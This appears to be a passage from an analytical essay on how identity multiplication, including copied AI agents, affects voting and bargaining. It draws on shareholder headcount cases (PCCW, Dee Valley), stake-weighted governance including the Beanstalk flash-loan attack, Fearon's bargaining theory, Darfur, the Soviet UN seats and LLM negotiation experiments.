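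There is no similar floor on a large voter's power. If one voter has 99 votes, another has one and a proposal needs all 100, each has an index of 1/2, and with more single-vote players the large voter's index falls further. Gafni and colleagues conjecture that large voters as a group never lose more than half of their power through splitting. Their extensive computer tests support this, but they have no proof. On the Banzhaf index, which treats all coalitions as equally likely, the power of large voters can exceed their share of the votes by any factor, so a forum that paid by that index would set no limit on their advantage.

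### Requiring both number and value

Company law has long used a rule that counts both stake and heads. A *scheme of arrangement* is a deal between a company and its shareholders or creditors that, once a court approves it, binds all of them, including those who voted against it. Bidders often use one to take over a company, because a successful scheme gives them every share. Under the British Companies Act 2006, the court can approve a scheme only if a majority in number of those voting support it and that majority holds at least 75% of the value voted.

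The first requirement is known as the *headcount test*. Lam reports in *Whither Headcount Test in Scheme Privatisations of Hong Kong-listed Companies?* that its defenders see it as a check on the value test, which a few large holders could otherwise use to force a deal on everyone else. In 2006, when critics warned that shareholders could get round the headcount by giving shares to friends, the British Attorney General called this a "theoretical possibility" and the government kept the test.

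The table compares three rules, assuming that each party can add as many heads as it likes.

| What a proposal needs | A party with 80% of the stake | A party with 1% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of heads | Can pass or block anything | Can pass or block anything |
| 75% of the stake | Can pass or block anything, even with one head | Can do neither |
| Both | Can pass or block anything | Can block anything but can't pass anything alone |

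Under the combined rule, extra heads can't pass a proposal that lacks enough support by stake. But they let a large holder remove the protection that the headcount gives small holders, and they let someone with almost no stake veto a deal that nearly everyone wants. Courts in Hong Kong and England have dealt with one case of each kind.

#### PCCW: extra heads to pass a scheme

PCCW was Hong Kong's leading telecommunications company. In November 2008, two shareholders who owned about 48% of it offered to buy out the rest through a scheme. They later raised their price from HK$4.20 a share to HK$4.50, but many shareholders still thought it too low. After the purchase, the company would pay a special dividend of at least HK$18.1 billion to the buyers and their allies. The purchase would cost about HK$15.9 billion, so the group would end up at least HK$2.2 billion ahead.

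The meeting took place in February 2009 after a five-week adjournment. Hong Kong's securities regulator alleged that nearly 500 people had received a total of 500,000 shares during the adjournment, in lots of 1,000. According to the South China Morning Post's *Judge says splitting shares not prohibited activity*, the regulator said that an insurance company's regional director had given the shares to employees and urged them to vote in favour. At HK$4.50 each, the shares were worth HK$2.25 million, about a thousandth of what the buyers stood to gain.

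The scheme passed by 1,404 votes to 859, with about 83% of the shares voted. The regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, attributed more than 800 of the 1,404 votes to share splitting and other artificial arrangements in *Court of Appeal publishes ruling in PCCW case* (2009). Without those votes, about 600 shareholders would have been in favour and the scheme would have failed.

The first judge, Susan Kwan, found that share splitting had occurred but approved the scheme because no rule in Hong Kong prohibited splitting. FinanceAsia reported her view that it would be unfair to disregard votes for the scheme when the court would not disregard votes against it. She also considered the insurance agents to be real shareholders who had voted in their own interest.

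The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned her decision. As Lam summarises the judgment, splitting on this scale left the court unable to tell whether the vote was fair, and the extra members had voted for purposes the other shareholders did not share. If courts tolerated this, everyone would register shares in the names of cooperative people and the vote would mean nothing. Splitting frustrated the purpose of the statute, so the judges didn't need a specific ban on it.

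To prove it, the Securities and Futures Commission spent about six weeks interviewing 91 witnesses and analysing more than 6,000 voting records, along with trading accounts and telephone records. An operator could register 800 agents in less time than one of those interviews took.

#### Dee Valley: extra heads to block a scheme

Dee Valley was one of two Welsh water companies. In late 2016 Severn Trent, a larger English water company, offered £18.25 a share for it through a scheme that Dee Valley's board recommended. A rival bidder was offering £17.06. Many employees, customers and local politicians wanted the company to stay independent.

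Erskine Chambers' *Dee Valley Group plc*, an account of the judgment by barristers who took part, describes how one employee, Mr Cashmore, then spent £8,420 on shares. Nine days before the meeting in January 2017, he presented forms giving one share each to 443 people, which increased the number of shareholders entitled to vote by about half. The company obtained a court order that let the chairman reject their votes, provided he reported the result both with and without them.

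| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new members | 363 | 32 |
| With the new members | 363 | 466 |

The 434 new members who voted held less than 0.03% of the shares voted, and holders of 87% of the other shares supported the scheme. A tie is not a majority, so 331 new members would have been enough to block it. At Severn Trent's price, their shares were worth about £6,000 in total, and the recipients could have kept or sold them afterwards.

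Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge, upheld the chairman's decision and approved the scheme. He held that people voting at a class meeting must vote in the interests of the class, which here meant the shareholders whose shares Severn Trent would buy. Hundreds of people had accepted a free share just before the meeting and voted the same way. He concluded that they had made up their minds to defeat the scheme and could not have considered what was good for shareholders. The court had to protect its procedure from manipulation, even if the people involved were sincere. He worried that the tactic would spread, saying "This could take off" (The Water Report, 2017).

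Identity verification would not have helped, because the recipients were 443 different people. Cashmore testified that he had not told them how to vote. More than 300 told the company that they wanted to save their own or a relative's job, or were worried about customers, suppliers or the community. They were a bloc only in that they shared an aim, and Cashmore had picked them by offering a share to anyone who wanted a say.

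In the judgment, Vos accepted that shareholders' interests can be complex and are not purely financial or short-term. Erskine Chambers asks why a long-standing small shareholder may then take jobs or the community into account while someone who joined last week may not. An appeal might have answered this difficult question, but the opposing shareholders decided not to pursue one. They had also cited an 1877 case in which a shareholder split his votes at an ordinary company meeting and won, so the ruling doesn't mean that splitting is always improper.

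Together, the two judgments treat both sides alike, as Kwan had wanted, but they do so by rejecting extra votes on either side. They rely on signs that are easy to see when an attempt is clumsy. Erskine Chambers considers the most important facts in Dee Valley to be the sudden increase in members, its timing and the fact that the shares were free. A party with AI agents could register them gradually, long before anyone proposed a deal, and give each a small stake of its own. Lam expected shareholders to adapt similarly, for example by handing out shares to employees before announcing a buyout.

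### What replaced the headcount

After the PCCW case, Hong Kong's government asked for views on the headcount test. For schemes involving listed companies, 124 respondents wanted to abolish it and 20 wanted to keep it. The government first proposed to keep it and let courts waive it where share splitting had distorted the vote. Lam objected that shareholders were unlikely to go to court over a scheme that had already failed, so a waiver might come too late to help.

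The law that took effect in 2014 went further for takeovers. It replaced the headcount with a second test based on value, under which a scheme fails if the votes against it exceed 10% of all the shares not held by the bidder and its allies. Other shareholder schemes kept the headcount, unless the court decided otherwise. Slaughter and May's *Two heads are better than one* describes how a judge still applied the old test to the takeover of Allied Properties, a Hong Kong company, and the Court of Appeal corrected the error in November 2020.

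Nobody can get around the 10% test by splitting shares, but it doesn't replace everything the headcount did. A similar rule in Hong Kong's takeover code already applied to PCCW, and the scheme satisfied it because the opponents held only about 8% of the shares that the buyers wanted. An honest headcount would have stopped the scheme. Lam replies that the 10% rule had blocked several other controversial buyouts, and that courts can reject a scheme that treats the minority unfairly. This is a reasonable answer for companies with a few substantial outside investors, but it offers less to a large number of people who each own very little.

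Britain moved more slowly. In 2020, Parliament left the headcount out of a similar new procedure for companies in financial difficulty, but kept it for ordinary schemes. In 2025, a government taskforce on replacing paper share certificates recommended dropping it for ordinary schemes too. *Digitisation Taskforce Unveils the End of Paper Share Certificates* (Austin, Inness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Treasury promised to implement all of the taskforce's recommendations. Linklaters' *Government adopts plan to digitise UK listed company shareholdings in stages* says this will require changes to the Companies Act.

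Digital shareholding makes the old headcount harder to defend. The test counts the names on the company's register, and under the new system all shareholders will hold their shares through intermediaries. Dee Valley already had this problem. One of its registered shareholders was a nominee company that held shares for 324 investors and supported the scheme, but it had only one vote in the headcount. If each of those investors had had a vote and voted the same way as the nominee, the scheme would have won by 686 votes to 466, even with Cashmore's recipients included.

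ShareSoc's *Digitisation Taskforce*, a response on behalf of small investors, asks the government to keep the test but count these ultimate owners instead. That would correct the count for nominees, but Cashmore's recipients would still have had votes, because each was the ultimate owner of a share. A higher minimum holding would make such gifts more expensive but would exclude the smallest investors, whom the test was meant to protect.

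Debt claims can raise the same issue, because creditors also vote by number and value. Erskine Chambers thinks the Dee Valley ruling is just as relevant where creditors can trade their claims. According to Lam, Hong Kong's government saw no such concern with creditors' schemes. But a creditor that can sell small pieces of a loan to allies has the same opportunity as a shareholder to add friendly voters, and software could make such sales quick and cheap.

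### The power of large stakes

A forum that counts only stake avoids these disputes but lets wealthy parties decide. If five parties divide $120 by a majority of stake and one of them, A, holds 51%, A can vote itself the entire sum. Under the British and Hong Kong rule of 75%, A would need allies, but anyone with more than a quarter of the stake could block any proposal.

Wealthy parties can also buy more power. Aziz and colleagues prove that a player who takes over another's weight always benefits, as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index. A party that would gain nothing by splitting its stake may therefore still gain by acquiring someone else's.

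Letting weight grow more slowly than stake is an obvious compromise, but it rewards a party for splitting its stake among several accounts, as did the rule that let a group's power grow more slowly than its size. If weight is the square root of dollars, a party with $100 doubles its weight by putting $25 under each of four names. Gafni and colleagues mention a 1946 proposal by Penrose to give countries seats at the United Nations in proportion to the square root of their population, but a country can't divide itself as easily as an account owner can open more accounts.

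A party can also use extra names to get around a cap on the weight of any one name, as it could with a cap on heads. When a party's weight is the sum of its names' weights, only a weight exactly proportional to stake removes every reason to split or merge. A forum that wants to limit the influence of the rich therefore still has to verify which principal owns each stake.

### Borrowed and rented stakes

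Stake is a reasonable basis for votes if the people who vote also bear the consequences. Someone who borrows a stake, votes with it and returns it doesn't bear them. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose members voted in proportion to what they had deposited, lost about $180 million this way in April 2022.

The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds to themselves and waited a day, as an emergency procedure required. They then took out about $1 billion in *flash loans*, which must be repaid within the same transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled. Depositing this money gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass the proposal immediately. The attacker took the funds and repaid the lenders in the same transaction.

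The attacker didn't need multiple identities or any lasting stake in the project. Counting deposits as they stood when the proposal first appeared would have stopped this particular attack. Requiring voters to leave their stake in place for some time after the vote would also help. Borrowing $1 billion for ten days at 10% annual interest costs only about $2.7 million, but the locked deposit would lose much of its value if the project's funds disappeared, and a lender would want security against that loss.

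Longer commitments keep honest parties from using the money for anything else in the meantime. They also don't stop someone from betting against the project elsewhere, so that the bet gains money if the deposit loses value. A forum can check that the deposit is there, but it usually can't see what else the depositor holds.

Computing power can also serve as a stake. The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin weighted votes by computing power instead of counting one per internet address, because someone could obtain many addresses. Dividing the same machines between ten names doesn't change a miner's chance of adding the next record. Likewise, ten copies of an agent would have no more weight than one unless their owner bought or rented more hardware.

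Weighting votes by computing power works in Bitcoin because the task is to keep a ledger that miners have a financial interest in maintaining. In most negotiations, computing power has little to do with who gains or loses. If several farmers were dividing a river's water, a rule based on computing power would let a data centre that needed none of the water outvote them all. A rule based on land or existing water rights would at least give the votes to people affected by the settlement.

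### Interests without capital

A rule based on capital leaves out other stakes people have in a company, such as the Dee Valley employees' jobs. A worker with one share had £18.25 invested and perhaps a whole salary at risk. If the law had counted only value, the workers' votes would have made no practical difference, whatever the court thought of their motives. Customers who couldn't easily change their water supplier were in a similar position.

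A broader definition of stake would include what each person could lose. A forum can check a deposit by looking at an account, but it may have to take a party's word for a possible loss. If larger losses brought more votes, every party would have a reason to exaggerate. An AI agent acting for a worker could write a long, plausible estimate of the damage from a takeover, and so could an agent acting for a competitor that wanted to stop it.

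A forum could instead give workers or customers a separate vote, so that a settlement needed their group's consent as well as the investors'. That would protect people with an interest in the outcome but no capital invested, though the group would have to count its members. Counting them from a payroll or a list of customer accounts would be easier than counting agents that anyone can register. A payroll would also have separated Dee Valley's employees from the friends and neighbours who accepted a free share, although some of those neighbours were customers with an interest of their own.

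## Whether copyable agents make a settlement harder to reach

A party that dislikes its share under a counting rule can refuse to settle and may then go to court, call a strike or start a war. Each of these is costly to both sides. By settling, they could avoid those costs and divide the savings, so both would usually prefer some deal to a fight. Fearon argues that an explanation of war therefore has to show what keeps the two sides from finding such a deal or sticking to it. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it. They may be unable to make binding promises, so one side expects the other to break the terms later. Fearon also allows that some disputes may have no intermediate settlement, though he finds this explanation less convincing. Copying makes a settlement harder to reach if it makes any of these problems worse.

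### Dividing the whole prize or only the gain

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it and loses 0.1 either way. Fighting is therefore worth 0.4 to each, so the bargaining range is every split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the parties divide the whole prize by heads and A takes part as two, A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. B would rather fight, because it expects 0.4 from fighting. The parties could instead give each side the 0.4 it expects from fighting and divide only the surplus by heads, meaning the 0.2 they save by not fighting. A's two heads would then take two-thirds of the surplus. A would end up with about 0.53 and B with about 0.47, so B would still prefer the deal.

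| A's heads | B's share if heads divide the whole prize | B's share if heads divide the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 (B fights) | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.10 (B fights) | 0.42 |

Adding heads cannot break the deal in the last column, which follows the Nash bargaining solution. It can break a deal under rules that ignore what each party could get by fighting. If both parties can copy under such a rule, each gets a net payoff of only 0.25 from the copying contest, so both would rather fight than enter it.

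Even under the riskier rule, A has no reason to register a second head if it knows that B will respond by fighting, since A would then get 0.4 instead of 0.5. The deal fails only if A misjudges B. For example, A may not know whether fighting would cost B 0.1 or 0.2. If the cost is 0.2, B would accept anything above 0.3, including the third of the prize it gets when A has two heads. If A thinks the two costs are equally likely, and nobody can change the list once it closes, a second head brings A 0.53 on average. That is more than 0.5, so A registers the second head and accepts an even chance of a fight. B could warn A that fighting would cost it only 0.1, but it would have a reason to say so even if the cost were 0.2. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and copying gives A a new way to gamble on B's cost of fighting.

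### Agreeing on the list

Before the parties can divide anything by heads, they have to agree on who counts. Counting A as two instead of one moves a sixth of the prize from B to A, which is almost as much as A and B would together save by not fighting. They can't settle the question by a vote of heads, because they would need an agreed list of heads to hold the vote.

Parties can usually compromise on an issue that seems to have no middle ground, such as whether A counts once or twice. They can add a payment, link the issue to another one, take turns or draw lots. Fearon therefore doubts that many disputes really lack a middle ground. He mentions Mafia families that apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In this dispute, A could register twice and give B a tenth of the prize, which would leave A with about 0.57 and B with 0.43.

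A lottery is less reliable. If the parties toss a coin to decide whether A counts once or twice, B's expected share is about 0.42, which is more than the 0.4 it expects from fighting, so it would agree to the toss. But if B loses, its share is 1/3, and it would rather fight than accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems, not a separate explanation for war. The coin toss illustrates his point, because it is a compromise that would work if B could bind itself to accept the result.

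Disputes over which agents to count can delay a settlement, but a payment can resolve them if the parties know roughly what each could get by fighting. They are harder to resolve when new agents can keep arriving, because each arrival reopens the question of whom to count.

### Copying after the deal

Party A can raise its share by making a copy before the deal, but party B can see the terms and refuse them. Copies that A makes later are a bigger problem if the settlement leaves decisions to future votes.

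Suppose that A and B put the prize into a joint fund, which pays out by majority vote with one vote per head, and that B gives up its ability to fight. With one head each, neither can take anything without the other's consent. If A later registers a second head, it can vote itself the whole fund. If B thinks A will succeed in this with probability *q*, an even split is worth 0.5(1 − *q*) to B, which is less than the 0.4 B expects from fighting whenever *q* is above 20%. They may then fight even though both would have done better under an honest version of the deal.

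A could offer B more than half of the fund to make up for the risk. That can work until *q* reaches 60%, when even a promise of the entire fund is worth only 0.4 to B. If A is certain to copy, no share is large enough, because A can take back whatever it promises.

This works like the breakdown of a coalition through copying, except that here the fear of it prevents the agreement. Whether the problem arises also depends on how the parties write the deal. B could take 0.4 in cash at the start and leave only the rest in the fund. Or the deal could require any later change to carry the digital signatures of the keys that signed the original, so that new heads would have no say. Neither remedy requires anyone to find out who is behind a new agent. Both suit a single payment better than a long partnership, where the parties have to keep making decisions and may have good reasons to admit new members.

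### Whether a promise covers a copy

B might also ask A's agent to promise that it will support the deal or add no more heads. If the agent then votes under a false identity, it has plainly broken its word, because the same agent made the promise and cast the vote. A copy is a harder case. If A duplicates the whole conversation, the copy will remember making the promise. If A starts the copy from its original instructions, or from a state saved the day before, the copy may know nothing about it.

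If a promise belonged to only one running agent, it would be almost worthless, since A could escape it by switching that agent off and starting another. It would be equally strange for every copy to take on the promise in full, because an agent that owed B $10 and then made two copies would turn one debt into three. If B owed the $10, A could collect $30 by copying its agent twice.

When agents represent someone else, the simplest solution is for the principal to make the promise. A then owes $10 once, however many agents it runs, and all of them have to vote as A promised. The parties can write this into the deal by making A responsible for every agent that acts for it, no matter when A started that agent.

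Enforcing this is harder, because B has to show that a new agent acts for A. A deposit that A loses if B proves a breach would help. In the joint fund, A would gain 0.5 by outvoting B. If B has an even chance of proving the breach and can then reverse the vote, a deposit of 0.5 is enough to remove A's incentive. If the chance is only 10%, the deposit has to be 4.5.

A copy that has become independent no longer acts for A, so the promise of A's principal doesn't obviously cover it. If the promise never covers such copies, A could release a sympathetic one just before an important vote, but if it always does, a copy can't vote freely because of something its maker said. A possible compromise is for a copy to take on the promises attached to whatever it takes from A, just as someone who buys a house takes on a neighbour's right to walk across the garden. A copy that received A's vote would have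 to use it as A had promised, while a copy that joined later with its own money would start without obligations.

### Loyal copies and independent ones

Copies with the same aims are still in effect one party. As with the redundant veto, they refuse only what the original agent would have refused anyway. If A has nine heads, B has one, and everyone must approve a proposal, the result depends on whether A's heads decide alike. If they do, and A and B each have an independent 90% chance of accepting, the proposal passes 81% of the time. If all ten heads had separate interests and each had an independent 90% chance of accepting, it would pass only 35% of the time.

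Loyal copies may also cooperate more easily than human allies do. Leaders of a political movement often want power for themselves, but copies that care only about A's total have no reason to mind which of them speaks for A. A can appoint a spokesman with a single instruction, and B can then negotiate with that agent and ignore the rest.

Extra agents could make a deal more likely. If Fearon is right that parties can often get past a deadlock by linking issues, it would help to have one agent work on the price, another on delivery and a third on trades between the two. This benefit comes from having more workers, so A would get it without more votes.

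An independent copy can make agreement harder because it may veto deals that the other parties would accept. If B can't deliver before June 10 and A needs delivery by June 20, the delivery date can fall within a ten-day window. If a former copy of A now serves a customer who needs delivery by June 12, and the copy's consent is necessary, the window shrinks to two days.

When the parties are dividing money, though, adding another independent party doesn't necessarily leave less room for a deal. Suppose the total is 1 and each party would lose 0.1 by fighting. Three contenders can then expect 0.7 between them from a fight, whatever their chances of winning. A settlement would save them 0.3, compared with 0.2 for two contenders, because the new party also loses by fighting. If the new party makes a deal harder to reach, it must be for other reasons, such as terms that suit nobody else, doubts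 about its strength, or the hope of holding out until the others have settled.

### When copies add strength

Copies that can only vote don't change the payoffs from fighting. Copies that can also do other work would help A win, because fifty agents can read more documents in a lawsuit, or watch more markets in a price war, than one can.

If a second agent raises A's chance of victory from 1/2 to 2/3, fighting is worth about 0.57 to A and 0.23 to B. The costs of fighting are the same, so the bargaining range is still 0.2 wide, but A's share now has to be between 0.57 and 0.77. Both parties would accept a two-thirds share for A, which is what A would get if two heads counted against one. An even split is no longer enough for A, so a forum that ignored the second agent and insisted on one would cause a fight.

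A rule designed to cancel the effect of copies can go wrong when the copies change what would happen without a deal. A headcount is still not a good measure of strength, because a false identity counts for as much as a working agent. It is safer to start from what each party could get by fighting and divide only the surplus from a deal among the parties, not among their agents.

A may also lose less by fighting if its copies do most of it. If that loss falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting narrows from 0.2 to 0.12. A deal is still possible, but a smaller mistake could now prevent one.

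Bargainers are likely to misjudge each other's strength when it comes from copies, because such strength is easy to hide or exaggerate. Suppose that A's copies give it a 75% chance of winning, but B still believes that the chances are even. A will demand at least 0.65 and B at least 0.4, which together exceed the whole prize. A can tell B about its copies, but it would have a reason to claim to have copies even if it had none.

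#### Fighting before the copies arrive

A more serious problem arises if A isn't strong yet but soon will be. Fearon argues that a shift in power doesn't by itself explain a preventive war. The rising side could offer concessions now and later, and the declining side might prefer those to a fight, but the rising side can't commit itself to the later concessions.

Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 1 every year for three years. A fight at any point decides who gets all the remaining prizes, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If they fight in the first year with even chances, each can expect 1.4. Sharing the prizes equally would be better, giving each 1.5.

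By the second year, however, A will have enough copies to win 90% of the time. Fighting for the last two prizes would then be worth only 0.1 to B. If the parties divide the surplus equally, B gets 0.2 for the two years together. Even if A gives B the entire first prize, B's total is 1.2, so B prefers to fight at once. A would promise to keep sharing equally, but after a year it would have a strong incentive to break the promise.

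This isn't peculiar to AI, since people can raise armies and companies can hire staff. Copying could make the shift much faster, and it is less visible than recruitment. But copies need hardware to run, so B may be able to inspect a data centre or limit A's computing power by contract, even if it cannot count A's agents.

### Civil wars with several parties

Civil wars offer some statistical evidence on whether extra parties delay a settlement. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, David Cunningham (2006) argued that a war lasts longer when more parties ("veto players") have to approve its end. Fewer agreements are acceptable to all, and the parties find it harder to judge each other's strength. They also change alliances and hold out for better terms. He tested the argument with monthly data on the parties to each war and found a strong correlation between the number of veto players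 and the war's length.

Knowt's *Study Notes on Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, a summary for students, reports that 90 of the 288 internal conflicts Cunningham identified had more than two parties. According to the notes, he used logit regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an event.

Cunningham (2012), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, reports that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two. The chapter is from *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, a book covering more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War, in which Cunningham also found that peace was shorter after wars with more veto players. If the same were true of commercial disputes, independent copies would delay settlements and make them break down sooner.

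The correlation may partly reflect reverse causation, because a long war gives rebel groups time to split and foreign governments time to join in. Monthly data help with this problem by showing how many parties there were at each stage, but a war that everyone expects to last may still attract more participants.

The larger difficulty in applying these results to copies is the definition of a veto player. *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012), another chapter of the book, describes veto players as parties with separate preferences and a cohesive organisation. According to the study notes, each party must also be able to keep fighting without the others. A's loyal copies would not have separate preferences, so A would count as one veto player however many copies it had. A copy that had developed its own aims might meet that requirement, but it would also need enough money,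 computing power or legal standing to continue the dispute alone.

Divided movements are a slightly closer comparison to copied agents, because their factions share a general aim. For *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Kathleen Cunningham (2013) collected annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements. The more divided movements were much more likely both to enter a civil war and to be in one. She attributes this to greater commitment and information problems. A shared cause doesn't make factions behave like loyal copies, since they can want the same thing for their people and still compete to lead them. Copies might have the same trouble if each wanted the credit or the payment for itself.

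### Splinter groups in Darfur

Two rebel groups began the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003. In May 2006, Minni Minnawi, a leader of the larger group, signed a peace agreement with the government, but his rival Abdul Wahid refused, and the group formally split. Darfur had 12 rebel groups by that November and 27 by January 2008. Dawn's *Darfur rebels making peace impossible* (2007) describes how each splinter group wanted its own place in the negotiations, while the government refused to change the agreement it had already signed.

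The Christian Science Monitor's *In Sudan, Darfur rebels risk obstructing peace* reports that most rebel factions had the same core demands but could not agree on who should represent the region. One person complained that "anyone with three cars" was coming forward with a claim. The leader of another rebel group dismissed some of his rivals as "individuals with mobile phones", according to the Mail & Guardian. His complaint resembles the suspicion that a name on a list of agents does not represent a separate party, although he also had an interest in making his rivals look unimportant.

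Giving each faction a seat at peace talks rewards people for splitting, but excluding one may leave out a group that can continue the war. In Sudan Tribune's *Darfur talks hindered by rebel divisions*, a spokesman for the African Union, which was helping to mediate, says that talking to seven or eight factions was not easy. But a Sudanese presidential adviser thought the government should let every faction take part if necessary, because leaving one out carried its own risks. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations reports a suggestion that the mediators take time to study the groups and how much influence each had. For AI agents, this would mean finding out what an agent could do if the talks failed before deciding whether to give it a seat, because a forum can safely exclude a copy that could do nothing.

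Some of the splits came from real disagreements rather than a wish for more seats. The Small Arms Survey (2006), a research group that listed Darfur's factions, describes one faction that attracted commanders who wrongly feared that their leader was about to sell out to the government. Another consisted largely of members of an ethnic group that Minnawi's faction had alienated by its abuses. These new groups were therefore more like independent copies than loyal ones.

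Splitting also differs from copying because it divides the fighters a movement already has, whereas a party that starts another agent keeps the first one at full strength. Darfur therefore shows how a growing list of claimants can hold up talks, but it is weak evidence that a party would deliberately multiply itself to get a better deal.

### The Soviet request for extra seats

A closer parallel to deliberate copying comes from the founding of the United Nations, where every member has one vote in the General Assembly. At the Dumbarton Oaks conference in Washington in 1944, the Soviet Union proposed that all 16 of its republics become members. *A League of Their Own*, a history of the Soviet part in creating the organisation, calls this one of the conference's two major sticking points, along with the scope of the great powers' veto. The Americans were so afraid of the proposal becoming public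 that they called it the "X-matter".

*Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State* records that Stettinius asked the Soviet ambassador to withdraw a request because it might jeopardise the talks. The ambassador agreed not to mention it again at the conference. The entry doesn't name the request, but the ambassador's remark about initial membership in the same exchange suggests it was this one.

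The Soviets raised the subject again at the Yalta conference in February 1945, with a smaller demand. The U.S. State Department's *Bohlen Minutes* record that Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked for the admission of three republics, "or at least two". He pointed to their size and wartime losses, and to the British Dominions, such as Canada and Australia, which had gradually become separate participants in world affairs. Roosevelt worried that giving larger nations more than one vote might undermine the principle of one vote for each member. Churchill, who wanted to keep the Dominions' seats, was more sympathetic.

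Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the Soviet Union could have extra seats, and Ukraine and Belorussia joined as separate members later that year. The concession led to a demand for more American votes. Roosevelt wrote to Churchill that the Senate might object if the United States were the only one of the three powers with a single vote. Churchill replied, in *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*, that the Americans should propose a way to express their equality. Stalin was also willing to give the United States extra votes. The United States eventually decided to ask for only one vote, according to an editors' note to the U.S. State Department's *Exchange of notes*.

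Time's *The Tangled Web*, a 1945 news report, gives a more dramatic version. Roosevelt told members of Congress that Stalin had asked for 16 additional votes, then settled for three in all after Roosevelt demanded one for each of the 48 American states. The minutes of the February 7 meeting show Molotov already asking for only two or three republics, so Roosevelt may have combined the Yalta request with the earlier one. Even as a joke, his reply was an effective argument because it showed what would happen if every party multiplied its votes.

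The dispute did not prevent a settlement, probably because the extra votes mattered so little. Time magazine considered the Assembly almost powerless and thought the power behind the votes would count for more than their number. The Security Council made the important decisions, and the Soviet Union had a veto there that a second Soviet seat would only have duplicated. The most serious damage was to trust. The three leaders kept the bargain secret for six weeks, and when a newspaper revealed part of it, the news angered several American politicians and diplomats from small countries, which had valued the Assembly as the one place where they would be equal.

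The republics resembled loyal copies in that a one-party government controlled their foreign policies. But they were real territories with millions of inhabitants, and there were only 16 of them, with no way to create another hundred before the vote. The two sides also disagreed about which existing members formed a bloc. Stalin wanted extra votes to offset the six held by Britain, the Dominions and India, while Time pointed out that the Dominions often acted independently. Parties with AI agents could likewise disagree about whether their agents vote independently.

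### Experiments with AI negotiators

Recent experiments show that language models can miss agreements even when the list of parties is fixed. In one of the games described by Ali, three representatives would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if they failed to agree. The second asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The first, who chose which plan went to a vote, instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second vetoed it, and all three received their no-deal scores. Another available plan would have given the first representative 57 points and still left the others better off than with no deal.

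In the final set of 60 games, the representative who stood to lose always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Under a rule requiring unanimity, the group adopted such a plan only six times. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, so deals were missed because the proposer chose other plans. Using the same model for all three roles did not lead the proposer to a plan that everyone would accept. This is a reason not to expect bargaining to be much easier between similar agents when their instructions conflict.

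The voting rule also made a large difference. In the games where 15 changes passed under majority rule at one group's expense, only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. More settlements are therefore not always better. If copying gave one party a majority, agreements might pass more easily because the losers would be easier to ignore.

Failure rates in these experiments depend heavily on the set-up. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) simulated negotiations with four families of models. In one set-up, all 135 runs with the models' built-in reasoning switched on ended without agreement, as did 179 of 180 runs without it. In another, which the study calls the ledger, the agents reached a negotiated ending in 141 of 180 runs under the same protocol. An experiment that added copies to the first set-up would have found almost no agreements, but the copies would not have been the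 cause.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies 2,400 episodes in which agents formed groups, and reports that prompting them to reason in five steps made the groups more stable. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has the same agents negotiate repeatedly, with a vote after every proposal, so that trust from one game can affect the next. That design could also show whether agents become less willing to settle with a party that has added heads before.

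None of these four studies tests copying, and published experiments that do are hard to find. Ali ran two copies of the proposer, but in separate versions of each game, to compare their choices. A direct test would let one party add voters to a game while keeping its payoffs from disagreement the same. The test could compare loyal copies with independent ones, and a rule that divides the whole prize with one that divides only the surplus. If the example of A and B is right, loyal copies will cause breakdowns under the first rule but not under the second. If they caused breakdowns under both, the agents would be reacting to something other than their payoffs, such as a sense that the extra voters were unfair.
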